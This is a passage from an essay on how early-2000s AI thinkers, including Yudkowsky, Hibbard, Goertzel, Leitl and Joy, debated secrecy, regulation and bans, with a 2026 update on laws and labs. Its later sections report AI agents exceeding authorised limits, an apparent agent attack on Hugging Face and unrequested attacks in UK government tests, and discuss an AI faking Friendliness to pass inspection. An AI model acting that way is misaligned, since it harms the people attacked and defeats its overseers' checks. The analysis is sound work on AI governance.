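His view of the problem partly explains this. He quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, as saying that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". If AI mainly lacks great ideas, a government gains only a small advantage from its money.

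Yet the US Defense Department was already paying for ambitious AI. By mid-2001 Lenat's Cyc had taken an estimated 500 person-years and $50 million, with funding from the department, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, among others. Goertzel had wondered that April how Cyc had kept going since 1984 with so little to show for it. Part of the answer is that a government backer does not need a product to sell within a year or two.

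Hibbard expected much more from the state. In an SL4 post of May 2003, he argued that people would become frightened once machines began to surprise them with their intelligence, and would demand that politicians act. He thought it plausible that the United States would start a project to build safe AI, like the Manhattan Project. To indicate the possible budget, he cited an economy of $10 trillion a year, federal spending of $2.3 trillion and a defence budget of $0.4 trillion. He thought government scientists would be as able as anyone else, while outlaw projects would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections.

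All this takes time, and Hibbard believed there would be plenty because he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades after them. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, no legislature could approve the money in time.

He admitted that countries with looser rules were "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would gradually disappear, and that democracies would build a safe machine first because they were richer. The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent, because the United States, the richest democracy, built the bomb first but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

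### Publishing and hiding

A project that publishes its work gets help from strangers, but some of those strangers may be careless or malicious. In 2000 Yudkowsky held back details of the Flare programming language because he feared that other people would release inferior versions. He had no such fear about his AI designs, because he thought anyone bright enough to build from them without his help would be bright enough to "do their own navigation", meaning to work out for themselves which futures to aim for. He was confusing skill with good judgement. Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that very intelligent people can be very wicked. A brilliant programmer may also disagree about the risks.

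In October 2000, someone on SL4 asked Goertzel about runaway AI and about misuse, especially if the programs became open source. Goertzel replied that he had few fears about an AI's own motives but did worry about "evil humans using AI in evil ways". Atkins (2000) forwarded the reply to the Extropians list in *Pointless Re*.

Goertzel illustrated the problem with a network of Webminds programmed to be compassionate and help one another. Somebody adds a selfish one, which accepts help and gives none. It does better than the others, so more people release selfish programs, and the cooperation breaks down. Goertzel considered a global authority that would allow only compassionate programs onto the internet, but concluded that it "will never work", because nobody owns the internet. He suggested instead that the compassionate programs should refuse to deal with selfish ones. They would first have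 to recognise the selfish programs, which he expected to learn to disguise themselves.

Atkins used Goertzel's message in an argument with Leitl, who wanted AI research to pause. He told Leitl that there were no "Turing Police", the force that restrains AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and that the Singularity Institute was not the only project. Goertzel was building Webmind, and another AI researcher, Hugo de Garis, was just waiting for faster computers. Leitl answered that perhaps there should be such a police force, though he didn't expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades. Less careful rivals give a careful group a reason to keep working, as Atkins argued, but also a reason not to publish everything.

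The two main projects shared a good deal with each other. In *`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that he and Goertzel had put off a fuller discussion until he could read the new documents on Webmind's design and Goertzel could read Yudkowsky's unpublished chapter on Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky's published plan was to keep the finished machine secret at first. He had earlier planned to run the seed AI on computers all over the internet, but dropped the idea partly because it would attract protests and regulation. Instead, the institute would run it quietly and have a small nanotechnology laboratory ready in the basement. He guessed that a superintelligence could develop full nanotechnology there in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. Its microscopic machines would then multiply in secret until they could disable the world's nuclear weapons, and the public would not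 find out until then.

Hibbard granted that there was "some chance" of hiding the first intelligent machines, "but probably not for long". He expected them to appear in a rich and open society such as the United States, where there are many whistle-blowers and exciting news tends to get out. He added that an AI with good values, whether built to his own design or the Singularity Institute's, would not want to bring about the Singularity in secret.

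The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's prediction required secrecy for a few weeks, while Hibbard was thinking of machines that would learn for years. The Manhattan Project suggests that even years of secrecy are possible in wartime. Although well over 100,000 people worked on the project, the government hid the bomb from the American public until 1945, but not from Soviet spies.

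### Who leads in 2026

Goertzel's expectation came closest of the three. Companies build the leading AI systems, and they sell early versions to help pay for later ones, much as Webmind tried to do. He was far off on the cost, though. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' combined capital spending plans for the year amounted to $1 billion, the upper figure in Yudkowsky's table, about every twelve hours, although not all of it was for AI.

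Hibbard foresaw the scale of spending better than the others did, since $725 billion is roughly the defence budget he cited, adjusted for inflation. But he expected taxpayers to provide the money. Private companies still lead, although in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI.

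Small groups mattered mainly as the starting points of larger efforts. Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to share its research freely. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it set up a profit-making arm because it needed far more money for computers. Yudkowsky had also moved from openness to a private team, but he did so believing that he would need less money for computers.

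The industrial route he gave up in 2000 was a better forecast than the small-team plan that replaced it. AI did become an industry, and writing software is one of its most important uses. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The main difference from the route he described is that the leading companies keep their best models private. Developers also release open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, but these score lower than the best closed models on general tests.

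Companies also use their strongest models internally before the public can, and sometimes don't release them at all. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October but that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The news got out, as Hibbard would have expected. But outsiders who know that a model exists still cannot examine it, and even its owners may not know what it is doing. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

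## Whether governments should ban, regulate or leave AI alone

In his SL4 post of 26 May 2003, which set out his case for happiness as a reward, Hibbard wrote that governments had three choices about AI. They could prohibit it, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* magazine. They could allow it without regulation, which by Hibbard's account was what the Singularity Institute and most SL4 members wanted. Or they could allow it and regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and that unregulated AI was politically impossible and almost certainly unsafe. He recommended regulation as "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

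Goertzel, whose message Hibbard was answering, thought the disagreement was mostly about takeoff speed, since a soft takeoff would leave time for rules and peer review and a hard one would not. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and admitted that this was not very reassuring.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so his readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of computers. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He argued as follows:

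1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (under which he included intelligent machines) can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but one robot can become many.
2. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and secret information. The new technologies need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.
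3. Companies develop these technologies for profit, and nobody profits from publicising the dangers.
4. Defences will not be ready in time and may be as dangerous as the threat. Drexler's proposed shield of protective nanomachines, for example, might attack the biosphere it was meant to guard.
5. The only realistic alternative is "relinquishment": limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

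Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that countries can give up a technology. The United States abandoned them unilaterally because they are hard to develop but easy to copy, so developing them would have helped arm its enemies. A treaty banning them followed in 1972.

The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. The treaty provided no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. Germ weapons also had no commercial market. Joy recognised that the market for the new technologies would make enforcement harder, and that inspectors would need access to trade secrets and private computers on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

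Hibbard described Joy as pessimistic about a ban, but Hibbard was the more pessimistic of the two. Joy had called verification a difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem. Hibbard saw no obvious point at which voters would agree to stop a technology that kept creating wealth and freeing people from work. He also thought that preventing outlaw AIs would mean stopping technical progress everywhere.

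Vinge expected bans to fail because, he argued, each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. But a government that believed a superintelligent machine would kill everyone would have no reason to build one first. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest when competitors doubt the danger or think they can manage it.

Other critics doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who pointed out that people still can't say whether cars have been good on balance. He thought it absurd to expect such judgements before a technology exists. This is a good argument against banning something like the car, but a serious chance of extinction is enough reason to reject a technology, even without a full account of its benefits.

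At a Stanford symposium in April 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle instead proposed an engineering safeguard, in which nanomachines would depend on broadcast instructions and be unable to act independently. That might control a simple replicator, but it offers little help with an AI, which is useful largely because it can work out for itself what to do.

### Choosing what comes first

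In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom took a position between those of Joy and his critics. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His list of such risks included a badly programmed superintelligence. He put the total risk at 25 per cent or more.

Like Vinge, Nick Bostrom doubted that governments could enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For instance, vaccines should come before engineered diseases, and defences against nanotechnological weapons should come before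 the weapons.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early, which Joy would have strongly opposed. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This reasoning holds only if the superintelligence is itself safe. Within AI, the same reasoning about the order of development would favour finding ways to control a superintelligence before finding ways to build one.

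Leitl proposed a different order, writing on the Extropians list in October 2000 that it was irresponsible to build superhuman AI before uploads. An upload starts as a human being, so he expected it to keep its compassion through at least the first few steps of self-improvement. But Leitl worked on molecular circuitry, which Brian Atkins told him was exactly what might open Pandora's box. Leitl conceded that AI builders would find such circuits very useful, but said uploads would be impossible without them. This is a general difficulty for Bostrom's proposal, because it is hard to speed up a safe technology without also speeding up a dangerous one that runs on the same hardware.

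### "Eugene's nuclear threat"

Leitl had argued that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if a project posed a convincing threat to the world. He compared himself to the Peacers, rulers in a Vinge novel who suppress dangerous technology by force. Yudkowsky (2000) quoted the remark about nuking facilities in *Eugene's nuclear threat* on 29 September, and the thread continued into October.

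Leitl defended his position by comparing the possible mistakes. If he was wrong, some researchers who wouldn't listen would be dead, but if they were wrong, everyone would be, and perhaps the inhabitants of other planets too. He wrote, "These odds sound good to me".

This reasoning could justify an attack on almost any laboratory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill twenty researchers and a disaster would kill six billion people. If only the number of lives matters, the attack is worthwhile when the researchers' project has more than a one in 300 million chance of causing the disaster.

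Yudkowsky replied that a mistake by Leitl could also kill everyone. If Leitl destroyed a project that would have produced a Friendly AI, humanity might be unable to stop runaway nanotechnology. For illustration, if the AI had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a 2 per cent chance of saving it from something else, bombing the project would cause a net loss of 60 million lives on average. The result depends on two probabilities that neither man could estimate.

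Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if everyone followed Leitl's rule. He argued that people who feared uploads could kill upload researchers, and that he himself would have the right to kill Leitl for favouring nanotechnology over AI. Leitl answered that people were already free to try such things, and that the real question was whether they could succeed. He also said his rule covered only threats on the scale of Armageddon, so it gave nobody a reason to bomb a company for selling genetically modified crops. But Yudkowsky's point was that people would disagree about which threats were that large.

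Finney listed four things that had to be true before a self-improving AI could kill everyone. The method has to produce an AI, and the AI has to keep improving without getting stuck, want to wipe people out, and succeed. If each of these had an even chance, the danger would be about 6 per cent, which is still far too high to ignore, so Finney's doubts don't refute Leitl's arithmetic. Finney's warning about overconfidence is better. He wrote that visions of the future can be so intense and detailed that people forget how many other possibilities there are.

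Finney also suggested that replacing humanity with a far more aware and curious form of life "may not be entirely evil". Samantha Atkins, another list member, was appalled and asked what standard of good he could be using if it lay entirely outside humanity. She also opposed Leitl, who had said he wanted to cull only the most dangerous research, by legal means and only until humanity was past its most vulnerable stage. She thought a cull without public support would be dangerous, and saw no way to tell when the vulnerable period had ended. When Leitl suggested screening the population for brilliant psychopaths and locking them up, she replied that sane people also make catastrophic decisions.

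By 3 October Leitl had become more specific. He thought enforcement would be oppressive, nasty and violent, but also responsible. He wanted no regulation until AI came near a dangerous level, because the field was already struggling. He also thought officials could monitor computing power, since even perfect software could not exceed human intelligence without powerful enough hardware. He saw little threat from the Singularity Institute, because it had few resources and had promised not to breed programs by artificial evolution. He was more worried about military research and Hugo de Garis.

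### De Garis's war

De Garis, an AI researcher, was trying to evolve artificial brains directly in electronic hardware. He forecast that disagreement over such machines would lead to a world war late in the twenty-first century, an argument he later set out in *The Artilect War* (2005). "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than people.

Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split into two camps. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects (artificial intellects) and would see this as an almost religious duty. "Terrans" would find even a small risk of extinction intolerable. Because artilects might be unbeatable once built, the Terrans would have to attack the Cosmists first. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis extrapolated from the growing death tolls of past wars and expected billions of deaths.

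Someone in the thread told Leitl that he was describing the "Artilect Wars" again, this time as a dirty, Vietnam-style war. Leitl said he didn't like where the logic led either, and that there must be a more constructive way out.

The most convincing step in de Garis's forecast is the early attack, because fear of a hard takeoff could lead to one even if neither side hated the other. His division of people into two camps is less convincing. In 2026 some of the people building the most powerful systems also call those systems dangerous and ask for rules, so they fit neither camp. De Garis also left out the possibility that both sides would accept inspections to avoid fighting.

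### Trusting the engineer

Yudkowsky suggested to Leitl that people should instead trust whoever built the AI. He expected one group to create one mind, which would bring about the Singularity. He argued that voting and laws make sense when people have to go on living together, but that this would be a single engineering decision, and more politics would only reduce the chance of a good result. He said that the wisdom to create an AI was a better qualification than the ability to use force. In a follow-up he wrote that any system of coercion would make things worse, and that the list's members, as "free-enterprisers", should know better than to propose one.

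This left the design team to inspect its own work. On 2 October Yudkowsky explained how the team would decide whether to let the AI improve itself without limit. The programmers would watch how the AI handled ambiguous instructions. They would also wait until it had gone through at least one major change of philosophy or architecture, without help, and stayed Friendly. If it ended up clearly more altruistic than its programmers and wiser about altruism, "then why not go for it?" But programmers who have worked on a system for years are poor judges of whether it should be released, and an AI that was only pretending to be Friendly could pass the same test.

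Hanson noted that a week earlier Yudkowsky had refused to trust the decentralised EarthWeb because it might make stupid mistakes over emotional issues, yet he trusted scientists because he considered them benevolent. Hanson called this "the Spock theory of who to trust". He argued that if scientists knew better, other people could learn this and would defer to them in a market without anyone forcing them to.

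Samantha Atkins objected that many teams would try to build such an AI, and asked why the well-meaning one should get there first. Yudkowsky's case for trust applied to a team that understood Friendliness, and he had no way to ensure such a team would finish first. He admitted he wasn't enthusiastic about relying on the competence of whoever did, but thought he had no choice. He could only publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

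Other arguments for leaving AI alone were more practical. Brian Atkins said that governments were extremely unlikely to outlaw intelligent software once it became a huge market. He asked whether officials were going to watch every line of code every hacker typed, in an age of strong encryption. Finney disagreed about the politics. He expected progress to be slow and visible, with commercial products at every stage, so the public would be arguing about intelligent machines long before any were superhuman. He thought people might well demand restrictions if they came to fear the dangers more than they valued the benefits.

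James Rogers, another list member, wanted caution without a regulator. He complained that most projects had given far more thought to building an AI than to releasing it, and proposed limiting its computing power until people had contingency plans. He argued that a limited AI would still be extremely useful and could earn the money to pay for safeguards. Yudkowsky's colleagues denied that their plans were careless. Rogers proposed no one to enforce his limits, which any team in a race would be tempted to remove.

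Libertarians often prefer liability to regulation, so that a company may do as it likes but must pay for any harm. In a note to his essay, Joy cited David Forrest's paper on nanotechnology, which shows why liability fails for extreme risks. No company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so if the law made it bear the full cost of that risk, it could never justify starting work.

### What Hibbard wanted inspected

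Hibbard expected the public to demand regulation. People already knew the dangers of AI from films and novels, and he thought they would no more accept unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. Without public pressure, he expected rich and powerful institutions to build unsafe machines for selfish reasons, and he thought even well-meaning ones might compromise on safety. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 1, but gave no calculation.

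In 2003 he opposed immediate regulation because he thought it would only hinder useful experiments. Once a project made a breakthrough, he wanted its designers to have to satisfy inspectors that their machine was safe. Inspectors would look above all at the values that guided the machine's learning, which he wanted to be human happiness.

He answered the objections he had met on the list:

- Officials are too stupid to understand the designs. Hibbard called this an ignorant prejudice, and said the designers would have to do the explaining. If some refused, others just as capable would cooperate.
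- Rules slow down careful projects and let careless ones win. He replied that the need to hide would slow an illegal project even more.
- Nobody can know what an AI is thinking. Hibbard agreed that people could not follow its individual thoughts, but said they could predict in general that it would try to satisfy its values.
- Inspectors could not understand machines designed by other machines. Hibbard would trust a safe AI to design its successors, and expected it to ask a second, independently designed AI to check its work.

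His answer about careless projects is good if a dangerous AI needs resources that are hard to hide, but his answer about an AI's thoughts is much weaker. An inspector can read the reward that programmers wrote down, but the machine may learn to pursue something different. Yudkowsky's example of the mannequins applies to inspections too. If inspectors approve the wrong values, every machine that passes will have the same fault, and an AI checking another AI's work may also have that fault.

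Hibbard kept arguing for public scrutiny after AI reached the public. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists a 2023 article, turned down by *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, that called for AI on the internet to be transparent.

### Laws and promises in 2026

Governments have since combined parts of all three choices. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and regulates many others. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Using a computing threshold is close to Leitl's idea of watching the hardware, and it largely answers Atkins's question about reading every hacker's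 code, because few hackers can afford that much computing.

But the EU has also delayed some of its rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that duties for "high-risk" uses will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

The United States has relied more on state laws and voluntary commitments. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers, a protection Joy had wanted. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. At the national level, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

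Finney's forecast has proved the most accurate, because AI improved in public view and people were arguing about its dangers well before anyone agreed that it was superhuman. Atkins correctly predicted that no government would outlaw such a large market. Hibbard was right that fear would get politicians involved, but he underestimated how long they might settle for voluntary measures, even after AI agents had attacked a real company.

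Officials have since shown that they can carry out useful inspections. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model. With its cyber safeguards off, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. But the institute measured the model's behaviour, not the values that Hibbard wanted inspectors to approve, and it has no legal power to block a release.

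The worry that rules would slow only careful projects applies more to voluntary promises than to laws. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A law that binds all competitors removes that reason for not pausing, at least within one country. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the leading developers, is asking for such a law.

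### Yudkowsky's call for a halt

Yudkowsky now wants a ban, the most drastic of the three choices. In the chapter he circulated in 2006, he called any strategy that needed everyone's cooperation unworkable and still hoped that a small group would solve the problem. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large training runs and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues for an international halt. The book suggests that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It also calls for a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI methods, which is relinquishment in Joy's sense.

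The change follows from the failure of Yudkowsky's assumption in 2000 that anyone able to create an AI would have to understand minds deeply. He trusted builders for that reason. Companies then produced powerful AI by training large networks whose workings they could not explain. If builders can succeed without that understanding, their success is not evidence that they should be trusted.

In 2000 he had also feared that delaying AI would let nanotechnological weapons arrive first. Those weapons haven't arrived, so that risk of delay now looks smaller, but Max More still objects that people whom advanced AI might save would die during the delay.

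Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to Leitl's than either man would have expected. Yudkowsky had asked for "no more talk of nuclear threats", but the treaty he defended in the January 2026 debate also depends on a threat of bombing. A treaty with published limits does differ from a private judgement that some laboratory has become too dangerous, and this answers part of Yudkowsky's old objection, since individuals would not get to kill whomever they feared. But Leitl had also spoken of acting through government, and a country that had not signed the treaty might see little difference if it were bombed.

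A halt would be easier to enforce than Joy or Hibbard assumed. Joy expected the dangerous technologies to need no large facilities, but Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists the largest AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Only a handful of companies can make the chips. Inspectors could find such places, unlike a programmer with an ordinary computer. This advantage will shrink if better methods let people train dangerous systems on less hardware, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a low limit on chips and a ban on research into such methods.

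Vinge's objection about competition is harder to overcome. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking. Neither agreed to stop developing AI, and a few days later Trump promised never to "stifle" it.
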